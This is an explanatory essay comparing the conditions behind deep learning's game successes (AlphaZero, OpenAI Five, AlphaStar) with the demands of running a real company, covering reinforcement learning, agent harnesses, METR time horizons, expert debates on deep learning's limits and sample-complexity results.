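# What deep learning lacks for long-term strategic action in the real world, compared with mastering games

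## What games provide that the real world does not

In deep learning, a computer adjusts the numbers inside a neural network with many layers until the network's outputs contain less error or earn more reward. Between 2016 and 2019, systems trained this way beat some of the best human Go players, chess programs stronger than any human, and champions of two difficult video games, but none of these systems could have run a small shop.

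Long-term strategic action means pursuing a real-world goal over weeks or years, through many interdependent decisions, among people who respond. Running a shop is an example. Millions of people manage it, while very few play Go at a professional level, so what is hard for deep learning systems differs from what is hard for people. Much of the difference comes from conditions that games meet and businesses do not, and how the game-playing systems learned helps show which of these conditions matter.

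### Training a neural network

A neural network is a calculation done in layers. The first layer receives numbers that describe the input, such as the positions of the stones on a Go board. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, combines the results and passes them on. The last layer produces an output, such as an estimate of who will win. The weights start out random, so the first outputs are useless. Training compares each output with a target and calculates the error, a single number that measures the gap between them. It then works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the error, and moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. Training repeats this procedure, called gradient descent, many thousands of times.

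Game-playing programs use neural networks because no table could store an answer for every position. The textbook *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) puts the number of possible positions at about 10<sup>47</sup> in chess and 10<sup>170</sup> in Go. A network has far fewer weights than that, so the same weights have to serve for many positions. This sharing lets a well-trained network also give useful outputs for positions that never came up in training.

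### Learning by acting

For most positions in Go, there is no list of correct moves to use as training targets, at least not at a level beyond the best humans. Reinforcement learning does not need one, because the system acts, receives rewards for good outcomes, and shifts towards the actions that led to them.

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook, reduces the problem of decision-making to three signals that pass between an agent, which makes the decisions, and its environment, which is everything else. At step *t* the agent receives a state *S<sub>t</sub>* and chooses an action *A<sub>t</sub>*. One step later it receives a reward *R<sub>t+1</sub>*, which is a single number, and a new state *S<sub>t+1</sub>*, and the loop repeats. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. In chess, the state is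 the position, the action is a move, and the reward is zero until the game ends, then +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum of all the rewards still to come:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + R_{t+2} + \dots + R_T$$

"Expected" means averaged over random events and the other players' possible moves. Because the sum runs to the final step *T*, a move that loses a queen can be right if it makes a win more likely.

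An episode is one complete run from start to final result, such as one game. After it, the environment returns to a standard starting state, and how that episode ended does not affect the next. The horizon is the number of steps, or the time, between an action and the results used to judge it. Many systems shorten it artificially by multiplying each later reward by a discount factor γ for every step of delay. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to the agent if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away. With the same γ, a reward 1,000 steps away is worth less than a ten-thousandth of its original value. For games with a definite end, designers can leave out the discount and let the final result count in full.

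### How AlphaZero trained

AlphaZero, developed by the AI company DeepMind, is a clear example of the whole procedure. It learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi without studying any human games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes a network that takes in a board position and outputs a probability **p** for each possible move and a value *v*, which estimates the final result on a scale from −1 to +1. Training then went through a cycle.

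1. **Search.** Before each move, the program ran 800 simulated continuations from the current position. Each one favoured moves that the network rated as probable, that had turned out well in earlier simulations, or that the search had seldom tried. When a simulation reached a position new to the search, the network estimated its value, and the program averaged that value into its record of every move along the path. The share of simulations that went through each move gave a new set of probabilities, **π**.
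2. **Self-play.** The program chose a move according to **π**, then did the same for the other side, and continued to the end of the game. The rules then fixed the result *z*.
3. **Training.** For positions from these games, gradient descent adjusted the weights θ to reduce one quantity:

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

4. **Repeat.** The adjusted network played the next games against itself.

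The first term of the formula penalises wrong forecasts. If the network gave a position the value 0.5 and the player then lost, which counts as −1, the penalty is (−1 − 0.5)² = 2.25. The penalty would have been only 0.04 if the forecast had been −0.8. The second term brings the network's move probabilities closer to those of the search, and the third keeps the weights from growing too large.

The network keeps improving because looking ahead 800 times usually produces a better choice than its first guess. The network is trained to predict what the search would have found, so the next search starts from better guesses and finds even better moves. Within 24 hours of starting from random play, AlphaZero reached a superhuman level in all three games. It lost none of its 100 match games against Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs.

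Three other systems beat top human players between 2016 and 2019. AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier program, learned partly from human games and beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. DeepMind also built AlphaStar to play StarCraft, a video game in which players build armies and fight in real time. In 2018, AlphaStar won test matches against some of the world's strongest players. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI Five beat the world champions of Dota 2, a video game between teams of five, by two games to none in April 2019.

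### The conditions behind these successes, and a company without them

Suppose a founder with some savings starts a company that sells temperature sensors for restaurant refrigerators. Three years later, the company either supports itself from sales or has closed. In the terms above, the founder is the agent, and the restaurants, suppliers, staff, rivals and regulators are part of the environment. This situation wholly or largely lacks six things that the game-playing systems relied on. Each absence suggests a limitation, but only experiments can show how serious it is.

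**Fixed and known rules.** AlphaZero had the complete rules of its games and used them to work out which position follows from each move, recognise the end of a game and score it. The founder has no such rules for working out what happens to sales if she raises the price by a tenth. She has to find out by intervention, which means deliberately changing something to see its effect. Even then, a mild winter or a rival's bad month may be the real cause of any change in sales. A lack of knowledge about causes may therefore be one limitation of deep learning in the real world.

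What she learns may also go out of date, because the market for sensors changes. Chess is a stationary environment, meaning that its rules and probabilities stay the same over time. Dota 2 was a partial exception among the games. Its publisher changed it during the ten months of training, and Berner and colleagues had to develop special methods to carry the trained network over to each new version. Another difficulty is transfer, which means applying what a system learned in one task or setting to another. DeepMind trained a separate AlphaZero for each of its three games, starting from random weights each time, so nothing learned in chess helped with shogi. A company meets new rules whenever it enters a new market or a legislature changes the law.

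Games provide a fast simulator, a program that computes what follows from each action, so a system can practice quickly and restart at any point. AlphaZero could play out hundreds of continuations in a fraction of a second, discard them all and play a different move, and it could do this over millions of games. Chelsea Finn, then a doctoral student in robotics at Berkeley, said in Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) that all of these results came from "settings where you can perfectly simulate the world." A company founder gets only one run, in real time, and cannot return to March and hire the other candidate. She could build a simulated market, but it would contain her own guesses about customers and competitors, and a system trained in it would learn to exploit the errors in those guesses. The lack of a simulator may rule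 out any method that needs a great deal of practice.

**A limited set of actions.** AlphaZero's chess network chose among 4,672 encoded moves, of which about 35 are legal in a typical position. OpenAI Five chose among 8,000 to 80,000 actions at each step, from a list that programmers had drawn up in advance. They shortened the list by limiting the system to 17 of the game's 117 characters and having hand-written code decide the order in which it bought equipment. The founder has no such list. She could write to a hotel chain, redesign the casing, borrow money, or give up sensors and sell the data instead. Most of these are long sequences of smaller steps that she must put together herself. A system that is weak at composition, which means combining known steps or concepts into longer or new sequences, would be hampered far more here than in a board game.

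Games provide a clear measure of success, such as checkmate in chess. A company's success is harder to judge. A healthy bank balance after six months may mean that sales are good, or that the founder has put off paying for a safety certificate that every large customer requires. She may want profit, growth, survival, a good reputation, or some mix she has never spelled out. Reinforcement learning needs a single number to maximize, so somebody has to decide how to weigh these goals against each other. Sutton and Barto warn that even a slightly wrong number can lead a program to pursue the wrong goal. For example, a chess program rewarded for taking pieces may find ways to take them and lose the game.

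**Short episodes.** Berner and colleagues put the usual length of a chess game at 80 moves and of a Go game at 150. A game of Dota 2 lasts about 45 minutes, which OpenAI Five divided into some 20,000 steps. All of these games end within hours, and the system then gets the result. In a company, a poor hire in the second month may do its damage in the second year, after thousands of other decisions, when it is hard to tell which one was to blame. This late feedback is one limitation. Another is that errors build up, because a company doesn't return to its starting position as a new game does. An angry first customer and early debts can still affect it in year three.

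Games let a system train against copies of itself, so it always has an opponent of about equal strength. OpenAI Five played 80% of its training games against its current version and 20% against older ones. Ilya Sutskever, then research director of OpenAI, told Quanta Magazine that the opponent immediately uses whatever the system discovers against it, so the system is always under pressure to improve. This method, called self-play, fits games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. A company founder, by contrast, deals with a buyer at a restaurant chain, an engineer who has another job offer, and a competitor that might prefer a merger to a price war. Each wants something different, and some of them gain when she gains. She can't copy the buyer and rehearse the negotiation a million times, and copies of herself would be a poor substitute.

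Some games also hide information from players, so hidden information is not a clear difference between games and business, though it is often cited as one. AlphaStar and OpenAI Five could see only parts of the map, and poker programs have beaten leading professionals without seeing their opponents' cards.

### From language model to agent

The systems people now try on tasks like the founder's are mostly language models. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it on an enormous body of human writing, but it still fits the reinforcement learning loop. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the policy as the model's probability distribution over the next token, given the text so far.

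On its own, such a model only produces text. Software called a harness turns it into an agent, a system that takes actions in a loop and sees their results, by giving it tools, memory and a way to act. For the sensor company, the harness might begin by giving the model a written goal, the current bank balance and a list of tools, such as sending an email, changing a price on the website or looking up an invoice. When the model writes a request to use a tool, the harness carries out the request, adds the result to the text and runs the model again. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the harness may also let it save notes to a file and read them later.

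Unlike AlphaZero, which learned one game entirely from practice, a language model has been trained on a great deal of writing about pricing, contracts and hiring, but it has had no practice in this particular business. It can take any action that it can express in text and its tools can carry out, so its options are much closer to the founder's open list than AlphaZero's 4,672 chess moves are.

An agent in the real world also lacks exact rules for searching ahead. To evaluate a price rise before making it, the agent needs a world model, an internal representation that predicts the results of an action. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the world model, which predicts the next state, from the agent, which selects the action. The paper also notes that different settings obey different kinds of law. Software follows the logic of its code, while a negotiation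 depends on beliefs, goals and norms, so a model may predict one well and the other badly.

Finally, a language model's weights normally stay fixed while it is in use, so the agent keeps what it learns about its customers only in its notes and current context. Storing this knowledge in the weights would require continual learning, which means learning lasting new things during use without losing old skills.

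The contrast with games is less sharp because reinforcement learning has returned at a later stage of training. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, notes that developers now train language models extensively on tasks that a program can grade automatically. A programming exercise with an automatic test is like a game in that it has a clear score and a definite end, and the model can attempt it as often as its developer likes.

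### METR's time horizon

METR also developed a widely used measure of how demanding a task AI agents can handle. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced this measure, called the time horizon. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. This differs from the horizon in reinforcement learning.

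The measurement has three steps. METR has skilled professionals attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long the successful attempts take. The tasks in the original set ran from single steps that take a person about a second to projects of up to 30 hours. One three-second task asks which of four files is a shell script (a small program of typed commands); an eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run many times faster. AI agents, each consisting of a model and its harness, then attempt the same tasks several times. Lastly, METR fits a curve for each agent:

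$$p_{\text{success}} = \sigma\big((\log h - \log t)\cdot\beta\big)$$

Here *t* is the human time for the task, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) = 0.5. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and the agent has a 50% chance of success, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. With natural logarithms and β = 1, an agent with a two-hour horizon would have an 80% chance of completing a half-hour task and a 20% chance of completing an eight-hour one. This is close to the real data, in which Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon for 80% success was four to six times shorter than the one for 50%.

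A two-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and agents usually finish them much faster. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems in a row as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because no problem depends on the others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) refitted the data with a more flexible curve and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes hardly differed in difficulty for AI systems. A tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

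For the sensor company, the main difficulty is that METR's tasks share several of the conditions that games offer. They are self-contained, their instructions are clear, and a program can score the result. None involves a conversation with a human over many turns. METR has also warned since May 2026 that its set of tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and three years of full-time work is roughly 6,000 hours. Even with longer tasks, a three-year horizon could mean either that the model can replace a person on a three-year project while a manager gives the usual feedback, or that it can do the whole job independently. METR says its tasks offer no way to decide between the two.

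## Which limitations researchers named, and why they disagreed

Comparing games with the sensor company suggests where deep learning might struggle in the real world, and researchers had named most of these weaknesses by 2018. They disagreed about whether more data and larger networks would fix them or whether AI needed methods that nobody had found yet.

### Marcus's ten limitations

The psychologist Gary Marcus, in *Deep Learning* (2018), listed ten limitations of the deep learning of the time. Half of them bear directly on long-term strategic action:

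- Deep learning needs a great deal of data. A person can use an invented word after hearing one definition, while a network works best with thousands or millions of examples.
- It transfers poorly. A system trained to play the video game Breakout failed when researchers changed the height of the paddle, so it had learned responses to particular screens and no general idea of a paddle or a wall.
- It has no natural way to deal with hierarchy, such as a clause within a sentence or a step within a plan, because it learns correlations between features that all stand on the same level.
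- It does not inherently distinguish causes from correlations. Height and vocabulary rise together in children because both come with growing up, but a network can learn the correlation without representing the reason.
- It presumes a largely stable world, which suits Go better than politics or economics.

The other five concern open-ended inference, transparency, the use of prior knowledge, trustworthiness and the difficulty of engineering with such systems.

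Marcus traced many of these to one problem: networks do well close to their training examples and fail further from them. He had shown this in 1997 with small networks that had to repeat binary numbers. He trained them only on even numbers. They then handled some even numbers they had never seen but failed on all the odd ones, answering 14 when given 15, for example. The last binary digit of an even number is always 0, so nothing in training had required a 1 in that place. A company's first product recall or lawsuit may be just as unlike anything in its records.

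Marcus wanted to keep deep learning. According to Axios' *A reality check for AI hubris* (2019), he and others wanted to build some basic knowledge into AI systems from the start, probably with help from symbolic AI, an older approach in which programmers spell out the relationships between things.

Much of this criticism was old. *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018) compares Marcus's list with earlier attacks on neural networks and identifies the argument about causation as new. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causal inference, had made that argument in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018). He thought that learning from statistics alone faces severe theoretical limits, whatever the amount of data, and that machines need a model of reality that they can use to imagine alternatives. If Pearl is right,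 systems that learn this way could still do well at most prediction and diagnosis. They would have trouble with tasks, such as setting a price, that require working out what a deliberate change would do or what would have happened otherwise.

### What 25 experts told Carla Zoe Cremer

Marcus's list is one critic's view and does little to explain why other experts were more hopeful. To find out, Carla Zoe Cremer, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, interviewed 25 experts in 2019 and early 2020 and published the results in 2021. Fifteen worked in machine learning or other parts of computer science, and the rest were philosophers, mathematicians, psychologists, neuroscientists and one engineer. She asked them about the limits of deep learning as a route to "high-level machine intelligence", which she defined as a system or collection of systems that does as well as an average adult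 on tests of the abilities needed for economically relevant work.

The experts named 40 limitations between them. *Canaries in Technology Mines* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2020) defines limitations collected this way, including some that the founder of the sensor company could have named. "Navigating brittle environments" means coping with irregular, complex settings that lack clear rewards and quick feedback. "Metric identification" means finding a suitable measure of success. The experts also named hierarchical decomposition (splitting a task into smaller parts) and continual learning.

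In interviews held before OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 in 2020, the experts also listed grammar, the comprehension of long stories, open-ended questions about images, and mathematical proof among deep learning's weaknesses. Language models can now do all of these. This progress gives the optimists some support, though probably less than it seems, because text and images are plentiful and a program can check a proof. Neither advantage carries over to environments with slow feedback and no clear reward.

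Cremer's optimists and pessimists differed mostly in degree. All 25 thought deep learning was useful, and few took a definite stance on whether it would be enough. Optimists thought the field might already have all the basic insights it needed, and that the remaining progress could come from trial and error with more computing power. One optimist thought that anyone who put the chance of human-level AI within ten years at 0.1% was far too confident in one view of the world. Pessimists thought essential insights were missing. One said deep learning worked well for well-defined tasks with large amounts of labelled data, but that this "doesn't describe many tasks we care about."

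Cremer identified five questions on which the two sides drew opposite conclusions from incomplete evidence. She chose her interviewees for the variety of their arguments, so the study cannot show how common any view was. She did all the interviews and coded the answers herself, and another researcher might have categorised them differently. Some of the disagreement may come from terminology, since the experts seemed to use words such as "abstraction" and "generalisation" in different senses.

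Researchers disagreed about how well networks form **abstract concepts**. Optimists were impressed that networks find useful ways to represent their inputs without any human knowledge of the subject. Pessimists thought that these representations were not abstract enough and failed to separate things that a person would distinguish. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, describes a related failure called shortcut learning, in which a network gets the right answers for the wrong reasons. For example, a network might use the salesperson's name to predict which restaurants will renew their contracts, because the best salesperson happens to look after the most loyal chain. Its predictions would be good at first but would get worse if she changed jobs.

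The dispute about **generalisation** was over how much weight to give success on test data, meaning examples held back from training. Optimists found this success remarkable, while pessimists objected that networks needed disproportionately more data for each new feature of a problem. Test examples also usually come from the same source as the training examples, so a good score is weak evidence of how a network would perform in a new market. *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* (2022) identifies the diversity of the training data as the bottleneck. This partly supports both sides, because more diverse data can make a network more general, but somebody has to find that data.

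On **explanatory models**, Cremer asked whether an intelligent system needs a compact model of what causes what, whether deep learning can build one, and whether this is feasible in practice. Pearl's argument is an answer to the second question, at least for systems that learn only from statistics. Optimists tended to think either that deep learning could achieve missing abilities of this kind or that intelligence doesn't require them. An experiment showing that a network reasons badly about causes is evidence against the first view but not the second.

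One question is whether deep learning supports, and requires, **intervention**, meaning learning by acting in a complex, real environment. A panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) argued in a 2025 report that it does require this. A system that only reads text or watches video typically learns correlations, while one that acts can form a causal model, test it and revise it. Text also leaves out everyday knowledge that writers assume their readers share. But the panel added that a physical body is not strictly necessary for learning about causes, and it left open whether simulators can become realistic enough to replace most real practice. An optimist could therefore accept that systems have to learn by acting and still expect them to do so mostly in simulation.

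### Would a complex environment be enough to teach planning?

Cremer's remaining question, the most important one here, was whether a sufficiently complex environment would be enough for deep learning systems to develop hierarchical, long-term planning. For example, the sensor company might aim to supply a hotel chain by next autumn. To do that, it needs a safety certificate, which requires a test report, which requires emailing a laboratory this week. The email's value depends entirely on the steps above it.

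The optimistic argument is that reinforcement learning should produce planning even if no programmer builds it in. In an environment full of problems that quick reactions cannot solve, a network that works out consequences in advance will get more reward than one that does not, so training should favour planning. Some of Cremer's interviewees expected reasoning and planning to appear in this way as systems grew. One said that existing techniques "would certainly work given evolutionary amounts of compute", meaning roughly the amount of calculation evolution needed to produce intelligence.

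Pessimists rarely believed that data and computing power alone would produce new skills. A network can earn reward without planning by using heuristics, rules of thumb that work well enough in the environment where it learned them. If heuristics earn nearly as much reward as planning and are easier to learn, the network may not learn to plan. A win in a complicated game would then be weak evidence of planning. Cremer suggested that researchers develop tests to distinguish planning from heuristics and look for games that only planning can solve.

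Model-free systems are better evidence than AlphaZero on whether a network can learn to plan, because AlphaZero's programmers wrote its look-ahead search. Model-free systems learn a policy without a built-in model of what their actions will do. *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019) describes a general-purpose network of this kind that beat the previous best results on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can make the puzzle unsolvable by pushing one into a corner. The network even outperformed model-free networks whose designs strongly favoured planning.

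Very good heuristics could still explain that result. Other researchers later looked inside the same kind of network and found plans that predicted the long-term effects of its actions. When they altered these plans, the network's behaviour changed, so the network was using them. This is fairly strong evidence that training can produce planning of some sort without a programmed planner, and it counts against the most pessimistic answer to Cremer's question.

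Sokoban is very different from running a company because it has fixed rules, a definite solution and unlimited attempts. The foraging world in the Kempner Institute's *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* is somewhat closer. Food grows in scattered patches that run out and slowly refill. To survive for long, an agent has to remember many patches and travel between them over hundreds or thousands of steps. Model-free agents learned to explore this world in a structured way and return to places they had visited. But an agent that starved or met a predator started again in a new arena, and a founder cannot restart this way after going bankrupt.

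The kind of complexity in an environment may also matter. According to one hypothesis about evolution, planning became much more useful when animals moved from water to land, because they could see far enough to compare several courses of action before acting. In murky water, quick reactions may have been more useful. If so, adding more objects and rules to a simulator would not necessarily make planning useful. The agent would also need enough time and information to benefit from looking ahead.

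Even if the optimistic answer is right in principle, it may not help in practice, because the environment required may be far more complex than any that researchers can build. *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* adds that reinforcement learning, despite its emphasis on exploration, ends up as short of varied data as other kinds of training. An agent can explore a simulator thoroughly and still learn nothing about what its designers left out.

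Language models learn from text full of people's plans, so training no longer has to produce planning from nothing. But this doesn't guarantee that a model can carry out a long plan, or repair it when something goes wrong.

### Surveys and the dispute over scaling

Later reviews named many of the same limitations. Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues (2024), in *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right*, reviewed research up to January 2023 and found that most systems completely lacked long time horizons, hierarchical plans and continual learning. They also warned that many of their claims about AI's limitations might be out of date within a year or two.

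The AAAI panel brought together 24 experienced researchers between summer 2024 and spring 2025. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that they found weaknesses in long-term planning, continual learning, causal reasoning and memory for particular events. AAAI also surveyed 475 people, mostly academics. TechSpot's *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy* reports that 76% thought adding computing power and data to current AI models was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities.

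This figure doesn't show how much respondents thought current methods lacked. Someone who expected AGI soon, after one modest addition to those methods, should have given the same answer as someone who thought the whole approach mistaken. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for example, names gaps while trying to build AGI. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI* highlights continual learning and world models from his list of what is missing. The figure also depends on who responded. Only 19% of respondents gave corporate research as their main affiliation, although companies train the largest models.

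Researchers who doubt that scaling will suffice also disagree about what to add. In the AAAI survey, 62% of those who answered the question thought that a system with human-level reasoning would need to be at least half symbolic. Marcus still holds a similar view, and in 2026 he extended his criticism to METR's time horizons. Sutton, the co-author of the reinforcement learning textbook, takes nearly the opposite view. He argued in 2025 that language models imitate what people write, when they should be learning from the results of their own actions. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, gives priority to world models learned from video and other sensory data. François Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzles for testing AI, judges intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills rather than by how many it already has.

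Researchers who expect scaling to suffice can point to the items that have dropped off Cremer's list. They can also argue that a system may not need the missing ability in its human form. Continual learning is a good test of this argument. A larger network does not by itself learn continually, and *Continual Learning*, discussing a 2025 attempt to define AGI, puts progress on long-term memory storage at effectively zero. But a large enough context and well-kept notes might substitute for continual learning for many purposes, in which case the gap would matter less than it appears to.

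The two sides have also become harder to tell apart. Developers now make models larger and also add reinforcement learning, tools and memory. An optimist can count all of this as scaling deep learning, while a pessimist can count some of it as the new methods that deep learning lacked. Cremer's interviewees already disagreed about what "deep learning" meant, and she expected its meaning to keep changing.

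### How much weight to give the experts

Forecasts are the weakest part of this evidence. In a 2016 survey, 352 machine learning researchers, few of whom had any training in forecasting, gave a combined estimate of a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 45 years. Individual answers ranged from high confidence that this would happen within a decade to a 10% chance by the end of the century. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) points out that such surveys cannot show who is right, why the experts disagree, or what would change their minds.

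Doubters and enthusiasts have both made predictions that were hard to justify at the time. Marcus's 2018 paper opens with a remark by Chollet that deep learning had reached "diminishing returns territory" in vision and speech by 2016–2017. In 2019 Axios reported that one computer scientist predicted deep learning alone could drive another 20 years of advances, and that an investor guessed 40. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, was more careful. He said the data supported continuing success but it was "impossible to tell how far that goes."

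Experts are more useful for identifying current problems. Cremer and Whittlestone recommend asking machine learning researchers about the limits of methods they use every day, and psychologists about the human abilities they find missing in machines, since both can answer from experience. People from such different fields keep naming planning, causal reasoning and continual learning, which is a good reason to test those abilities first. Their agreement does not show that the weaknesses are permanent, or that a system needs to overcome all of them to run a company. Cremer suggested that pessimists set tasks that would make them more optimistic if solved, and that optimists then try to solve them with deep learning.

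## How much experience learning takes

Marcus's complaint that deep learning needs a great deal of data is the easiest of his ten to quantify. In reinforcement learning, a problem's sample complexity is the number of trials, usually episodes, that a learner needs to find, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose expected return is within ε of the best possible. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, ε = 0.05 allows the policy to win up to five percentage points less often than the best policy.

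### Telling two strategies apart

Suppose the founder of the sensor company wants to know whether to sell directly to restaurants or through distributors. Suppose also that, unknown to her, 50% of companies like hers survive their first year with direct sales and 55% survive with distributors. How many such companies would she need to watch before the difference became clear?

Each company either survives or fails, and at a survival rate *p* this result has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), or 0.25 when *p* is 50%. If *n* companies try each strategy, the gap between the two observed survival rates has a standard error of √(2 × 0.25/*n*). Statisticians commonly want a test that gives a false alarm only 5% of the time and detects a real difference 80% of the time. For that, the real difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors, which leads to:

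$$n \approx \frac{16 \times 0.25}{0.05^2} = 1{,}600$$

Comparing two strategies takes 3,200 trials in total. AlphaZero played about 1,350 training games of chess per second, so it could collect that many results in less than three seconds. If each trial is one company operating for a year, the same test takes 3,200 company-years. A restaurant chain with 3,200 branches could run such a test in a year, but a founder with one company can't.

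This arithmetic applies to people as well as machines. Nobody who sees only survival or failure can detect a five-point difference from a handful of companies, so good founders must be relying on something else. Some differences are much larger and take fewer companies to detect. If distributors raised survival from 50% to 70%, about 100 companies per strategy would be enough. Some results also arrive much sooner than survival. To find out whether a new sales email raises the reply rate from 5% to 10%, the founder needs to send about 440 of each version, which she could do in a week. Whether more replies lead to survival is a separate problem, known as credit assignment. Most importantly, she starts with knowledge she did not have to collect herself.

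### How much practice the game systems had

Silver and colleagues report how many games AlphaZero played. OpenAI published an estimate of OpenAI Five's experience in years of play. The figure for AlphaStar comes from a news report, HotHardware's *DeepMind’s AlphaStar AI Achieves StarCraft II Grandmaster*.

| System | Practice | Time taken | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million games | 9 hours | Rules only |
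| AlphaZero, shogi | 24 million games | 12 hours | Rules only |
| AlphaZero, Go | 21 million games | 34 hours | Rules only |
| OpenAI Five | About 45,000 years of play | 10 months | Random play |
| AlphaStar | About 200 years of play | 44 days | Human games |

A person who played ten games of chess a day for 50 years would finish about 180,000, less than half a percent of AlphaZero's 44 million. AlphaZero passed Stockfish after four hours. If it played at a steady rate, it had played about 19 million games by then.

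Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, supposed in *Openai dota 2 bot ai five 5v5 matches* that a person needs roughly 12,000 to 20,000 hours of play to become a Dota 2 professional. OpenAI Five's 45,000 years of play come to about 394 million hours, which is 20,000 to 33,000 times as much. Part of that play was spent adapting to changes in the game and in the program itself. When Berner and colleagues trained a second system, Rerun, on the final versions of both from the start, it used about a fifth of the computing power and won over 98% of its games against the original. If practice fell in proportion, Rerun still had several thousand times as much practice as a human professional.

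OpenAI Five also learned little from each game. Berner and colleagues found that training on the same data two or three times could halve the speed of learning, and that using it eight times might prevent the system from ever becoming competent. Data only a few minutes old also slowed learning, because an earlier version of the policy had produced it. A founder has to keep learning from the same few events for years. The OpenAI Five results come from small-scale experiments with one training method, and other methods reuse old data much better.

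The comparison with people is somewhat unfair, because a new Dota 2 player already knows what a map, an enemy and a purchase are, and can ask a friend for advice. OpenAI Five had to learn what everything was for by trial and error. But prior knowledge can't explain the whole gap, since people also learn some things quickly with very little of it. Marcus cites an experiment in which seven-month-old infants learned abstract, language-like rules in two minutes.

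AlphaStar had far less practice than OpenAI Five, but it had a head start from human games. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* describes a league of agents that learned from both human games and each other's. According to DeepMind (2019), the league's first agents were all trained by supervised learning, in which a network learns to reproduce given examples. This probably saved a good deal of practice, but the amount is hard to estimate because the two games differ and AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of players without beating all of the best. The league also contained many agents, so the figure of 200 years may understate their combined practice.

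Berner and colleagues expected their method to work for any continuous contest between two teams in which one side's gain is the other's loss, provided a computer can simulate hundreds of thousands of copies in parallel. The number of copies mattered more than their speed, so the training games ran at about half normal speed, which let the machines handle slightly more than twice as many at once.

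### Do longer episodes need more practice?

Running a company involves far more decisions than playing a game of chess, so it seems obvious that learning to do it takes more episodes. Theorists have studied how many episodes learning takes in a simplified setting, where an agent faces *S* possible states and *A* actions and makes *H* decisions per episode. The agent can see which state it is in but does not know at first where each action leads.

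Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*, settled the case in which the rules may differ at every step. If each step can earn a reward between 0 and 1, the number of episodes needed is, apart from logarithmic factors:

$$\frac{SAH^3}{\varepsilon^2}$$

No algorithm can do better in the worst case. The ε is squared for the same reason as the 0.05 in the distributor example: halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of trials. *S* and *A* appear because the agent has to try every action in every state. Part of the *H*³ appears only because the error is measured in units of reward, and a longer episode can earn more reward. If ε′ is the error as a share of the maximum total reward, the formula becomes *SAH*/ε′². Doubling the number of decisions per episode then doubles the number of episodes needed, because the agent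 has to learn the rules of each step separately.

A simplified version of the sensor company might have ten possible situations, three options each month and 36 monthly decisions. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the formula gives 10 × 3 × 36/0.05², or 432,000, as the number of three-year runs of the company needed to learn a policy within 5% of the best.

If the rules stay the same from month to month and the total reward of an episode can never exceed 1, an algorithm can learn from a number of episodes that grows only with powers of the logarithm of *H*. Going from 36 decisions to 36,000 roughly triples that logarithm. Wang, Du and colleagues (2020) proved this bound in *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?*, which disproved Jiang and Agarwal's 2018 conjecture that the number of episodes must grow at least in proportion to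 *H*.

The result makes sense because a longer episode also provides more observations. If the rules stay the same throughout, the agent can apply what it learns in month 2 to month 30. The algorithm of Wang and colleagues stores the outcome each time it takes an action in a given state. To evaluate a new policy, it builds an artificial episode from these records by looking up a stored outcome of the action the policy would choose, moving to the resulting state and repeating. It collects new real episodes only when the records are likely to run out. The algorithm evaluates a long list of policies in this way, and the list is certain to contain a nearly optimal one. The list grows quickly with *H*, but the number of real episodes depends only on the logarithm of the list's length.

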